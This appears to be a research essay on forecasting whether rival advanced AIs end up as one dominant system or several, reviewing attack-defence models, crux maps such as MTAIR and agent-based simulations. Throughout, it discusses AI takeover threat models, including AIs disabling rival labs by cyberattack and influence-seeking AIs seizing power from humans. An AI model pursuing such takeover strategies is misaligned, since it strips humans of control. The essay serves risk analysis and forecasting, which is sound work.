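Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest limiting what each AI knows about the others. This reverses the usual view of wars between states, that rivals with good information can often settle instead of fighting. The two authors assume that AIs cannot settle, because the leader could take a concession and then attack anyway. If some AIs could bind themselves irrevocably, as Bostrom suggests, this obstacle would disappear. According to the draft, successful bargaining would favour multipolar outcomes.

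Letting either AI choose to attack or defend changes little. The second AI's attack succeeds only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the first AI's defence time, so the first AI would have to defend much more slowly than the second attacks. Uncertainty about who is ahead has a bigger effect. Suppose two AIs know that six months separate them, and each thinks it has a 50% chance of being the leader. Each then thinks it is less likely to win and more likely to be attacked, both of which make defence more attractive.

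With more than two AIs, a would-be sole winner has to satisfy the condition against every rival. If all the rivals need the same time to defend and are equally hard to attack, only the nearest one matters, since those further behind are easier to beat. Extra rivals still make a sole winner less likely, because they divide the attacker's resources and probably narrow the gap to the nearest competitor. If the rivals have different weaknesses, each attack can also fail for its own reasons. A leader with an independent 0.92 chance of beating each rival would beat all of them with probability 0.78 if there were three and 0.43 if there were ten.

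Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still doubt that adding rivals is a good safety policy. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide against building such AIs, or to detect and disable dangerous ones, and a method that aligns one design might not work on a very different one.

### After the first exchange

Every version of the model has a single round. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein justify this by supposing that the first interaction between two AIs probably settles whether the outcome is unipolar, and they leave longer sequences to later research. This assumption is reasonable if the first AI wins, because its rival is gone, but much less convincing if both survive. In the model, a completed defence protects an AI against all attacks forever, whereas real attackers would keep developing new methods. The survivors could also merge or sign a treaty. The model's outcomes therefore describe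 the configuration just after the first exchange, which may not be the end state.

Suppose the surviving AIs have a 10% chance of consolidating into one in any given year. The probability that they are still separate after ten years is then 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. In the example where the model gives a 0.003 probability of a single winner, the probability that one AI is in charge ten years later would be 0.65. The result is sensitive to the 10% figure, which is only an illustration. At 2% a year, the probability that the AIs are still separate after ten years would be 0.82.

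Whether several agents eventually become one depends mostly on whether the yearly chance of consolidation falls. A constant chance, however small, eventually makes consolidation nearly certain. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, because the surviving agents fortify themselves and learn to deter each other, the probability that they never consolidate is about 81%. These figures ignore the possibility that a single AI later splits, which would make multipolar outcomes more common. A forecaster who thinks multipolarity will last should therefore be able to say what would make consolidation less likely over time.

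### One aligned AI in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer multipolar outcomes because they think humans would be safer in them. In their thought experiment, every new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. They judge that humans would be more likely to survive in the second world, and compare humanity to small states, which often have influence as members of coalitions. They admit that a long war between AIs could kill humans as bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer.

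The advantage depends on the population staying diverse. Suppose humans are safe with probability 0.5 as long as there are many AIs, and when the AIs consolidate, each is equally likely to win regardless of its values. The winner is then aligned with probability 0.1, the same as if there had been only one AI from the start.

| Years after the first exchange | Humans safe, if 10% a year consolidate | Humans safe, if 2% a year consolidate |
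|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The draft's argument for multipolarity therefore applies mainly to the period before consolidation. People could still use that period to improve alignment. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that a world of many AIs allows several attempts at alignment, because people can learn from the first AI's flaws when they build the next. If they raised the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 30% before consolidation, a randomly selected winner would be three times as likely to be aligned. But the same post describes how competition could favour AIs that spend nothing on helping humans. Aligned AIs would then tend to lose, and the chance of an aligned winner could fall below 10%.

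The thought experiment also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If all developers use similar methods, a flaw in those methods could affect every AI. In the extreme case, the 10% would mean a 10% chance that all of them are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, and a large population would be no safer than a single AI. Real cases probably lie between this extreme and full independence, so the benefit of having many AIs should be smaller than the thought experiment suggests, even before any consolidation.

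### Whether several AIs would stay separate

Researchers disagree about how easily a leader could turn a small advantage into a decisive one. Kokotajlo's story of a soft takeoff, in which progress is fast but gradual, depends on a leader turning a modest head start into a decisive strategic advantage. About a year and a half later, he withdrew his main argument for it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

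He had reasoned that a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to conquer the world since the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of three years would be enough if progress became ten times faster, and about four months if it became a hundred times faster. Leads of that size are fairly common. But he wrongly assumed that a lead measured in years would stay the same as progress accelerated. Suppose the world discovers 100 important ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the world starts to discover 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for a decisive advantage has shrunk tenfold, but so has the leader's actual lead, so it is no closer to that advantage.

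Kokotajlo compares two projects that discover everything for themselves to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also helps the follower, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the 20th century.

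He did not rule out the possibility. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Spying and leaks might also speed up less than AI research, which would make secrets easier to keep. How much this matters depends on whether AI accelerates the whole economy or mainly AI research, and neither extreme seems likely.

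People also disagree about how large an advantage a project needs to defeat everyone else. Economists tend to think it must first control a large share of the world's output or computing power. History suggests it can start with far less. Hitler had access to only a minute fraction of the world's resources in 1920, but controlled much of Europe twenty years later. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about companies, which he imagines taking over a government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it. By his account, Paul Christiano accepted that a major nation might get far enough ahead to win a war, but not that a smaller entity such as a company could.

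The two intuitions are partly about different steps. Small groups have often captured a state, which then had to deal with all the other states. Germany's conquests ended when a coalition defeated it. An AI that had quietly taken control of one government would face the same problem.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge centres his case for lasting multipolarity on coalitions. He says that to become a singleton, an AI would first need to improve itself in much less time than the length of its lead over its rivals. If its capability doubles every week, a six-month lead allows 26 doublings, which multiply its capability by about 67 million. If it doubles every three months, the same lead multiplies its capability by only four, and rivals who improve at the same rate will stay that far behind. Millidge says that training a new model takes three to six months today, and that buying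 chips and power takes months or years. He also thinks that returns to self-improvement probably diminish, but he holds this view only weakly, because an AI might learn new skills without retraining.

A fast enough AI would still have to act before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack on competing laboratories would be the quickest method and that political influence would usually take too long, since elections happen every few years. This resembles the comparison of attack time with lag and defence time, except that the attacker's own improvement also uses up part of the lead.

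An AI that fails to win quickly might still outgrow the others, because bigger agents have more resources to invest. But the others can anticipate this. Suppose one AI has 30% of all power and five others have 14% each. It has more power than any two of the others combined, but less than any three. Millidge draws on multiplayer strategy games, where weaker players usually unite against a leader until two roughly equal alliances face each other for the rest of the game. He expects something similar among AIs, a "somewhat stable AGI oligopoly", which could persist indefinitely if the members all seek power relative to each other.

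This could plausibly make the yearly chance of consolidation fall, but there is little evidence for it. Game players, as Millidge acknowledges, communicate instantly and care mostly about winning, unlike many historical states. Games are also usually zero-sum, whereas AIs could gain more by agreeing to divide the universe's resources in proportion to their power, which Millidge suggests as a way out of the stalemate. Such a deal might keep them separate, or it might need an enforcer powerful enough to become a singleton. Millidge calls confident predictions on this subject "foolhardy".

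His argument also implies that safety measures that stop a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals would stop an aligned AI from disabling misaligned rivals. Such measures therefore make a world with many AIs more likely, whether or not that is safer. A race between laboratories has a similar effect, because a smaller lead gives the winner less time to act.

Even if several AIs stay in balance on Earth for a long time, one might still come to dominate later. Millidge describes how this could happen when AIs begin to send self-replicating probes to other stars. He thinks defence has the advantage over such distances, so whoever settles a region first would probably keep it. An AI that could stop the others from launching probes, perhaps by cutting off most of their energy, would end up with most of the reachable universe even if its rivals survived on Earth. It would have to maintain the blockade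 for thousands or even millions of years.

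## Putting changes in polarity into a crux map

The chance that rival AIs will become one depends on other disputed questions, such as how fast AI improves and how well laboratories keep secrets. A crux map can show these dependencies by making each disputed question a node and drawing arrows between related ones. Once people assign probabilities to the nodes, software can calculate what those probabilities imply about the outcomes. One detailed public map has a node close to polarity, but it covers only one moment.

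### The Modeling Transformative AI Risk map

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of controversial hypotheses about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their overseers intend. They wanted to help researchers identify and discuss their disagreements. They left out some premises that hardly anyone in the field disputed and didn't try to list every reason for or against a hypothesis.

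The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built a much larger model on this diagram. David Manheim, Daniel Eth, Aryeh Englander and others presented it in a series of posts that began in July 2021, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and summarised it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). They used Analytica, a program whose diagrams can also carry out calculations.

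An arrow in the MTAIR map means that information about one node should change the estimate for another, even if neither causes the other. For example, an early expected arrival of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost all economically useful information work) would suggest that few breakthroughs are still needed. The map runs from technical progress and analogies such as human evolution, through the speed of AI takeoff and the success of safety research, to several kinds of failure.

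### One node and three routes

One of MTAIR's nodes covers whether high-level machine intelligence will be "distributed by default", meaning that many projects around the world will have the capability rather than one or a few leading projects. The node separates few from many, whereas the usual polarity label separates one from several, so the node would group three evenly matched AIs with a lone superintelligence.

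Several considerations feed into this node. Capability would become more concentrated if one project made a sudden jump, if high fixed costs kept competitors out, if projects kept their work secret, or if leaders absorbed or eliminated the laggards. It would spread if imitation were cheap or if AIs traded code and ideas with each other.

The answer affects which of three routes to a decisive strategic advantage is most likely. Several AIs might gain it together as a coalition, the first AI might gain it before it has any competitors, or one AI might overtake the others after several already exist. On every route, the would-be winner has to get past "governing systems", which include states, laws and rival AI projects. Anyone supplying the probabilities could easily count the same rivals twice, because they affect both the distribution node and the obstacles the leader faces.

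MTAIR calls whoever gains a decisive strategic advantage a "project", and a coalition counts as one project. The outcome is therefore the same whether six AIs make a temporary deal or one AI acts alone, a catastrophe caused by a misaligned project. MTAIR calls its other outcomes "loss of control", and they can occur only if nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. Two of them follow the two parts of *What failure looks like*, the slow slide under flawed proxies and the collective seizure of power by influence-seeking AIs. In the third, AIs do what their users want, but competition between users destroys most of what those users value.

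A takeover by a coalition is hard to distinguish from a collective seizure of power. If a thousand influence-seeking AIs disable human institutions in the same week, where the event belongs on the map depends on whether they acted as a coalition. A forecaster would need something like the earlier coalition test, plus a test for whether the AIs coordinated at all, before assigning a probability to either outcome.

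The MTAIR team acknowledged several limits of the map. Its logic is more binary than they think justified, and its outcomes should be less discrete. It also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some AIs are aligned and others are not.

The map also has no way to record the order of events. Suppose thousands of AIs gradually take over the economy, by 2046 people can no longer reverse this, and in 2055 one AI defeats all the others. People lost control to a population of AIs. But because one AI eventually gained a decisive strategic advantage, the map, read literally, rules out "loss of control" and groups the scenario with takeovers by a single project, even though the advantage came nine years after people lost control.

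### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much one node can leave out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7 chance of a distributed start, defined here as one with at least two comparable projects. If the start is distributed, a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage with probability 0.1, and a single system overtakes its rivals and gains one with probability 0.2. If it is not, the first mover gains the advantage with probability 0.5.

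| Start | What happens | Who holds the advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Rivals form a coalition that wins | Several AIs | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Distributed | One AI overtakes its rivals | One AI | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Not distributed | The first mover wins | One AI | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Either | Nobody gains the advantage | Nobody | 0.64 |

The chance that someone gains a decisive strategic advantage is 0.36. Distributed starts account for 0.21 of this, or 58%, so most of these futures would be labeled multipolar if the label were based on the start. Suppose also that humans lose the ability to respond at the moment someone gains the advantage. Coalitions then account for only 0.07 of the 0.36, or 19%, at that moment. A planner who used 58% as the chance of having to stop several cooperating AIs would overestimate that chance threefold.

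The 0.36 is not the probability of a catastrophe, since the winner might be aligned or might choose not to use its power. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 also assumes that a coalition and a single system cannot both gain the advantage. But one member of a winning coalition could later overtake the others, so the map has to continue to the end state.

Suppose half of the winning coalitions end with one member in charge, and one in ten sole winners later splits into rivals. The probability of ending with a single system is then 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.5, or about 0.30, and that of ending with several AIs is about 0.06. These totals are close to the figures at the decisive moment, 0.29 and 0.07, so comparing only the totals would miss that 45% of the endings with several AIs now come from takeovers by a single system. In those cases, anyone who planned to play the rivals off against each other during the takeover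 would face only one AI.

### Rebuilding the node

The first step in representing changes in polarity is to replace the distribution node with three polarity nodes, for the start, the decisive moment and the end state. Each takes one of the three usual values (single-system, multipolar or population-level). Arrows lead from the start to the decisive moment and from there to the end state. The same counting rule must apply to all three nodes, or the map will show splits that never took place.

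The next step is to add nodes for the events that drive each change. MTAIR's existing inputs can supply some of them, because its distribution node mixes starting conditions with later events. For example, high fixed costs are a starting condition, while leaders absorbing or eliminating laggards is an event that could turn a distributed start into a concentrated one, so it belongs between the start and the decisive moment. Between the decisive moment and the end state, the map needs events that MTAIR does not model, such as a winning coalition breaking up or a winner's copies becoming rivals.

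Once the event nodes are in place, the earlier configuration and the events determine the later configuration. If the start is multipolar and the event is "one system disables the rest", there is a single system at the decisive moment, and this needs no separate estimate. The uncertainty is now in the event nodes. The Lag-Attack-Defense model can supply the probability that the first of two AIs disables the other, and MTAIR has a rough method for the slower route of economic growth. It assumes that a project responsible for more than half of world output has in effect taken over without a fight. The outcome then depends on whether the project's lead is long enough for it to grow that large. Suppose the project produces 1% of world output and doubles its production every month while everyone else's stays constant. It would pass the rest of the world in just under seven months, so a one-year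 lead would be enough but a three-month lead would not.

Each node that depended on the distribution node then needs an arrow from the node for the relevant moment. Whether rival projects could restrain a leader depends on the distribution at the start. Whether people could still switch the AIs off depends on the distribution at the decisive moment. Whether endless competition destroys most of what people value depends on the end state, because competition has to last to have that effect.

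The remaining step is to represent feedback. The MTAIR map is an acyclic graph, so no sequence of arrows leads back to where it began. (Analytica draws some two-headed arrows between modules, but they only show that one module displays a copy of a node from another.) Contests between AIs, however, contain loops. One AI pulls ahead, the others unite against it, and the lead shrinks until someone pulls ahead again. A map can represent this by giving each round its own nodes, so that the lead in round one affects whether the others unite in round one, which affects the lead in round two.

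Treating a loop as a single round can badly distort the result. Suppose that in each round there is a 0.3 chance that one AI pulls ahead, and a 0.6 chance that the others then unite in time to stop it. The chance of a sole winner in one round is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Over five rounds with the same odds, it is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 0.47. The defenders might learn to unite faster, in which case the later rounds need their own probabilities.

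Rounds can also be calendar years, which suits forecasts because people can check the answer to a question about 2032. But the decisive moment could then fall in any year, so each year needs another node to record whether humans have lost control yet. Nodes for the three moments are simpler and are enough for classifying scenarios.

### How recent maps treat polarity

Many of the quantified maps published in 2025 and 2026 concern misuse by people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each attack scenario as a Bayesian network, a map without loops in which the probabilities at each node depend on the nodes that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when AI-assisted cyberattacks pose an intolerable risk, with phishing as its case study.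 A map of phishing can usually omit a polarity node, because even if a criminal runs fifty AI agents, the agents all work for one attacker.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) is a closer fit for a polarity path. It turns stories of AI catastrophe into acyclic graphs of events, including events in which AI agents act, and uses them to reason about the likelihood and severity of losses. A coder could attach a configuration to each event without changing the basic method. Chin's pathways have a similar step-by-step form but no probabilities.

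Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, pursues MTAIR's aim with a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Meyer reports that it extracted a network from Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI in minutes instead of weeks, though extraction is imperfect and validation is preliminary. This could make maps much less work to build, but it is unlikely to fix how they treat polarity. Carlsmith's argument holds for one AI or many, so a faithful extraction would probably have no node for the number of AIs.

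Surveys have the same limitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives each risk one likelihood of catastrophic harm. For competitive dynamics between AI developers or states, the figure is 16.6%, with a 95% interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. This risk begins with several competitors, but the figure doesn't show how much of that likelihood comes from futures in which one of them wins.

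None of these maps and surveys appears to track the number of agents over time. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why such maps are rare. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they found that most risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against a fixed defence. They write that modellers can add nodes for successive times, but that this adds many parameters and more uncertainty. They suggest replacing static models frequently or simulating the agents directly instead.

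### What the extra nodes cost

A single polarity node with three configurations needs two probabilities, because the three sum to one. A map with separate polarity nodes for the start, the decisive moment and the end state needs 14. The start needs two, the decisive moment needs two for each of the three possible starts, and the end state needs two for each of the three possible configurations at the decisive moment.

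Fourteen probabilities is close to the minimum for a map that covers all three moments. This count assumes that humans lose control. If the map allows them to keep it, the decisive moment needs a fourth value and the total rises to 17. The count also assumes that the start affects the end only through the decisive moment. A winner that emerged from a crowd of rivals might be more likely to split than one that never had any, perhaps because it spread copies of itself widely to defeat them. Allowing for such effects requires two end-state probabilities for each of nine histories, which raises the total from 14 to 26.

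Separate event nodes can require even more probabilities. If each of the six kinds of event gets a yes-or-no node in both intervals, with a probability for each of three configurations, the map needs 36 probabilities for the events and two for the start. Using one event node per interval, with a value for each of the three configurations that could come next, keeps the total at 14. A separate node for an event is worthwhile mainly when somebody could influence the event or when other parts of the map affect its probability.

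The probabilities also depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45; fourteen have 91. Most current risk models assume that parameters are independent. According to the workshop paper, this assumption is rarely justified. It would be a poor one here, because someone who thinks AIs can easily make binding deals should expect more coalitions to win and expect them to last longer.

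Other nodes also need more estimates. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of human extinction for 27 combinations of states if it depends on all three polarity nodes, but for only three states if it depends on the end state alone. So each outcome should have an arrow from one polarity node unless there is a strong reason for more.

Estimating all 14 probabilities may not be worthwhile. Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that finer detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". Someone who only wants to know what defenders will face can leave out the end state, which reduces the number of probabilities to eight. The 58% and 19% in the worked example came from only four probabilities.

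### What to ask experts first

A forecaster should settle what the terms mean before asking experts for numbers. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, MTAIR's post on collecting expert judgements, notes that asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is unhelpful if people have different ideas of what it is. The team planned to start with a sorting exercise, in which experts group cards bearing terms and explain their choices. They had tested it among themselves but not yet with outside experts. For polarity, the cards could include "coalition", "merger", "project" and "copies of one model". Two experts who expect the same events will probably give different answers about takeovers by several AIs if one groups "coalition" with "merger" and the other separates them.

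The exercise also separates two kinds of disagreement that averaging would mix up. Two experts may draw the same map but disagree about a probability, or they may disagree about which nodes and arrows belong in it. In the second case, the map needs two versions. If both versions rank the same policy highest, the disagreement matters less for the decision, however far apart their totals are.

Once the terms are clear, the order of questions should depend on how much each answer changes the result. The table shows the effect of raising each input of the worked example by 0.1 while keeping the others fixed.

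| Input raised by 0.1 | Chance that someone gains the advantage (was 0.36) | Share held by coalitions (was 19%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed start, from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.34 | 24% |
| Coalition wins after a distributed start, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.43 | 33% |
| One AI overtakes its rivals, from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.43 | 16% |
| First mover wins, from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.39 | 18% |

The distribution of AI at the start has the smallest effect on the total, although it is the only one of these four inputs that a single polarity label would record. The effect is small because the chance of an eventual winner is fairly similar from either start, 0.3 and 0.5. If the first-mover chance were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the starting distribution would matter three times as much. The coalition probability has a large effect on both columns, so it is a good input to investigate first, followed by the chance that one AI overtakes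 its rivals. Questions about the end state can wait until a decision depends on it.

Questions about transitions are also easier to answer when they name observable conditions. For example, if at least three developers each control 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2028, what is the chance that one controls more than half by the end of 2032? *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents conditional forecasts as a way to put numbers on qualitative models when experts disagree about mechanisms as well as probabilities. Computing power is only a proxy for power, but the question will have a definite answer that forecasters can learn from if the condition comes true.

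People still disagree about whether many narrow questions work better than one broad one. In an online exchange about cyber risk, a commenter asked whether experts would do better by estimating the annual damage directly. Krys, who co-wrote the workshop paper, replied that narrower questions had worked better in his team's sessions with experts. He treated it as a separate issue whether a model can reliably combine the narrow answers into an overall estimate. For polarity, a forecaster can check this with little extra work by also asking the experts directly how likely a takeover by several AIs is, before showing them the map's estimate. If their direct answer is 40% and the map gives 7%, either some of the probabilities are wrong or the map lacks a route that the experts have in mind. Asking them to describe how such a takeover would happen should show which.

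## Letting the number of agents vary in an agent-based simulation

A crux map needs new nodes for every round of a contest, so a map of many rounds becomes unmanageable. An agent-based simulation applies the same rules at every step, for as many steps as the modeller wants. Those rules determine whether the number of actors can change during the simulation.

Many models fix the number of agents in advance. Axelrod (1995), in *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, notes that game theory takes as given who the actors are. The Lag-Attack-Defense model starts with two AIs, and no third can appear. A modeller can run a fixed-number model with two, five and ten AIs to see how the outcome depends on the number, but this won't show which number is likely to arise or how long it will last. A fixed number is good enough for a contest that ends within days, before any agent could enter,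 merge or split.

In other models, the number of agents is a result of the simulation. Political scientists built several of these in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had just broken up and modelers could no longer treat states as permanent. Two are useful starting points for simulating AIs that combine and separate.

### Axelrod's tribute model

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, built a model in which actors extort payments from each other. Ten actors stand in a circle, each with a starting wealth between 300 and 500. Every year, three actors chosen at random may demand tribute from a neighbour. The neighbour either pays 250 (or everything it has, if that is less) or fights. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other's wealth. Each actor then receives 20 from the harvest at the end of the year.

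The actors follow simple rules of thumb. An actor scores each possible target by multiplying the target's weakness by the amount it could pay. Weakness is the difference in wealth between the two, divided by the demander's wealth. An actor with 500 would score a neighbour with 400 at 0.2 × 250 = 50 and a neighbour with 200 at 0.6 × 200 = 120, so it would choose the poorer one. The target fights only if it would lose less by fighting than by paying. Here it would lose 200 by paying and 125 by fighting, so it fights, and the demander loses 50. The demander now has 450 and the target 75. If the demander returns, the target would lose everything whether it fought or paid, so it pays.

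Each pair of actors also has a level of commitment, which rises by ten percentage points when one pays the other or they fight on the same side, and falls by ten when they fight on opposite sides. When two actors fight, others join the side they are more committed to and contribute a percentage of their wealth equal to that commitment. An actor can reach a distant target only if every actor in between joins it.

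No territory changes hands in this model, so the number of actors stays at ten. New actors appear only in the pattern of commitments. Axelrod defined a cluster as a set of actors who are all at least 50% committed to each other, then checked whether clusters behaved like states, with control over their members, collective action and recognition by outsiders. They mostly did. No member fought its cluster's strongest actor, and outsiders considered the cluster's joint strength when they chose targets.

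Under the coalition test, a member that pays because resisting would cost at least as much is in a similar position to Hungary in the Warsaw Pact, so a coder would probably count the cluster as one centre of power. In many cases, though, one or two actors belonged to both large clusters, and a coder would have to divide their power between the two before calculating shares.

Axelrod ran the model five times for 1,000 years with the same parameters and got five different histories. In one, four actors grew rich and nobody fought after year 200. In another, three actors were rich for most of the period. Then, in year 911, a weak actor started a war that drew in all the others. The richest actor was slightly committed to one side, so it contributed 10% of its wealth. Each war increased that actor's commitment to its allies, so it contributed more to the next. These wars destroyed over three-quarters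 of the world's wealth. A strong AI that protects many weaker ones might be drawn into costly conflicts in the same way.

Starting wealth did not predict success. Fourteen of the fifty actors ended with wealth above 10,000, and half of them had started with less than the average. Strong actors continued to rise and fall even in runs of 10,000 years.

In one variation of Axelrod's model, every actor could reach every other, as navies can, and a single powerful actor tended to dominate. AIs on a shared network are closer to this case than to a circle of neighbours, so putting them on a grid for convenience may produce more centres of power than the same rules would without the grid. Axelrod presented his model only as proof that simple local rules can generate larger actors, and thought nobody would expect its answers to be accurate for the real world.

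### Cederman's models of conquest

Lars-Erik Cederman let simulated states absorb each other in the article *Emergent Polarity* (1994) and the book *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997). In the book, he found that fierce competition for power can produce unipolarity instead of the balance of power that many theorists expect.

The political scientist David Lazer described the book's first model in a 2001 review. The world is a grid of 20 by 20 small states, some of them predators and the rest content with what they have. Each state receives a random amount of resources in every period. A predator attacks a neighbour if its overall advantage is large enough, and conquers it if its local advantage is large enough. The number of states left at the end depends on these contests.

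In Cederman's model, defensive alliances and technology that favours the defender both made it more likely that one empire would eventually take over. This was the most surprising result, because many scholars expect both to keep several powers in existence. Both slowed the growth of every predator, but once an empire had grown large enough, it had no serious rivals because the same obstacles had kept the others small.

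Cederman's model is a useful check on the one-round Lag-Attack-Defense model of two AIs, in which a quicker defence can only help the second AI survive. In Cederman's model, strong defences can protect small states for a long time but leave none of them able to resist the first state that breaks through. A policy of making every AI hard to attack might therefore preserve many AIs early on but produce a single winner later.

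Lazer questioned whether this result holds in a world that already consists of a few great powers, which is also the more relevant case for a handful of leading AI developers. He also noted that mountains, seas and ethnic boundaries limit real expansion. Cederman tried a version in which large states collect fewer resources for their size, but did not include geography of this kind.

*Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) describes a later version with more detailed rules, which starts with 900 states on a 30 by 30 grid. A state typically attacks when it has about 2.2 times its neighbour's resources on their shared border. If it wins, it absorbs the territory. If it captures the capital of a larger state, that state collapses. Conquered provinces pay tax to the new capital, but the rate falls with distance to about 20%, so distant conquests add little.

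In one run, the number of states fell from 900 to 66 by step 500. Cederman then introduced a military innovation that lowered the attack threshold by 10%, and each state had a 0.1% chance of adopting it in any step. By step 10,000, six states were left. A coder who labelled this run at the start, after 500 steps and at the end would label it population-level the first two times and multipolar the third, if 66 small states count as a population.

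### Deciding on the rules

A modeller first has to decide which properties of each agent to track from one step to the next. For an AI, these would usually include its power, its goals, the hardware it depends on and its ties to other agents. The model also needs to include humans if it is meant to show when they lose control. Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, criticised simulations of world politics for including only states and leaving out companies, interest groups and ethnic groups. Including only AIs in a model of human loss of control would be a similar mistake.

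Each of the six events that change the count needs a rule, and the modeller has to settle several details for each.

| Event | What the rule has to specify |
|---|---|
| Entry | How often new systems appear, how much power they start with, and whether a strong leader makes entry harder |
| Copying | What a copy costs, and whether it obeys the original |
| Splitting | What triggers it, and how the parts divide the resources |
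| Merging | Which agents can merge, and whether both must agree |
| Joining or leaving a coalition | How much members contribute, and when they can leave |
| Elimination | The chance of success, and whether the winner gains the loser's resources or destroys them |

A modeller can leave out an event, but should do so deliberately. In Axelrod's model, no agents enter or are eliminated, so only the coalitions can change.

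The merging rule also has to specify what the new agent inherits. The simplest choice is to add the two agents' power together, but under Cederman's tax rule a conqueror gets only part of what it has won. Goals are harder to combine. If an AI that values human welfare merges with a larger one that doesn't, the new agent might have the larger one's goal, a weighted mixture of the two, or a goal set by bargaining between them. If one of the two was allied with a third AI and the other was at war with it, the rule also has to specify which relationship survives.

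When an AI splits, the change in the effective number of AIs depends on how its power is divided. If one of two equally powerful AIs splits into equal parts, the effective number rises from 2.0 to 2.7, but if one part leaves with only 1% of all power, the number stays at about 2.0.

The order of events within a step can also change the result. Suppose A and B agree to merge in the same step in which C attacks B. C faces a stronger opponent if the merger comes first, but A may have nobody left to merge with if the attack does. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) describes BioDynaMo, software in which the creation or removal of an agent becomes visible to the others in the next step. This delay prevents some conflicts, but a modeller should still randomise the order of actions, or one agent may gain an advantage by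 being first in the list.

The stopping rule can determine the result by itself. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation of overconfident states, ends each run after 50 steps without fighting or when only one state is left. That rule suited a study of which kind of state wins, but it would be a poor one for studying polarity, because no run could show a winner breaking up afterwards. A fixed end date avoids this problem but may come too early. If Axelrod had stopped his simulation at year 800, he would have missed the collapse of his richest actor.

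Logging takes little compute, so the simulation should record more than the final count. For every step, the log should include the head count, the effective number, the largest share and every event with the agents involved. It should also record each new agent's parent, so that a coder can later apply a different counting rule without rerunning the simulation.

The date of the decisive moment is harder to log, because it depends on what humans could still have done. One way to find it is to save the whole simulation at regular intervals and restart it many times from each save, with the simulated humans making the strongest response that the rules allow. If they recover in 80 of 200 restarts from month 30, in 9 from month 36 and in none from month 42, the decisive moment falls between months 36 and 42, though the chance of recovery from month 42 could still be as high as about 1.5%. Cederman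 used restarts for a different purpose, running the 66-state world 30 times from step 500 for each size of innovation. The worlds differed considerably by step 10,000.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

The arithmetic of merging and splitting is easier to see in a model with almost nothing else in it. Suppose there are n agents and each pair merges at rate m, so that in a short time t the chance that a given pair merges is m × t. With k agents there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the average wait for the next merger is

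2 / (m × k(k − 1))

Adding up these waits from n agents down to two gives the average time until one agent is left:

T = (2/m) × (1 − 1/n)

With ten agents and a merger rate of 0.1 a month for each pair, the average time until one agent remains (T) is 20 × 0.9, or 18 months. On average, the first seven mergers take less than five months, and the world then has three agents for about 3.3 months and two agents for 10. A coder who looked at this world on a random day before the last merger would be more likely than not to find exactly two agents, even though it started with ten. The total time varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 11 months.

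The last two agents often have very unequal power. If the ten agents start with equal power and merging adds their power together, every split of the ten original shares between the last two is equally likely, from one and nine to nine and one. In four of these nine splits, one agent holds at least 80% of the power. A run could have two agents for ten months while one was so far ahead that the other was irrelevant.

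With merging alone, every run ends with one agent, because no other ending is possible. Now suppose each agent also splits in two at rate s. In the long run, the count rises from k to k + 1 as often as it falls from k + 1 to k, so

P(k) × s × k = P(k + 1) × m × k(k + 1)/2

where P(k) is the share of time with k agents. Rearranged, this gives P(k + 1) = P(k) × (2s/m) / (k + 1). That is the pattern of a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with parameter 2s/m. Zero is excluded because the last agent has nothing to merge with.

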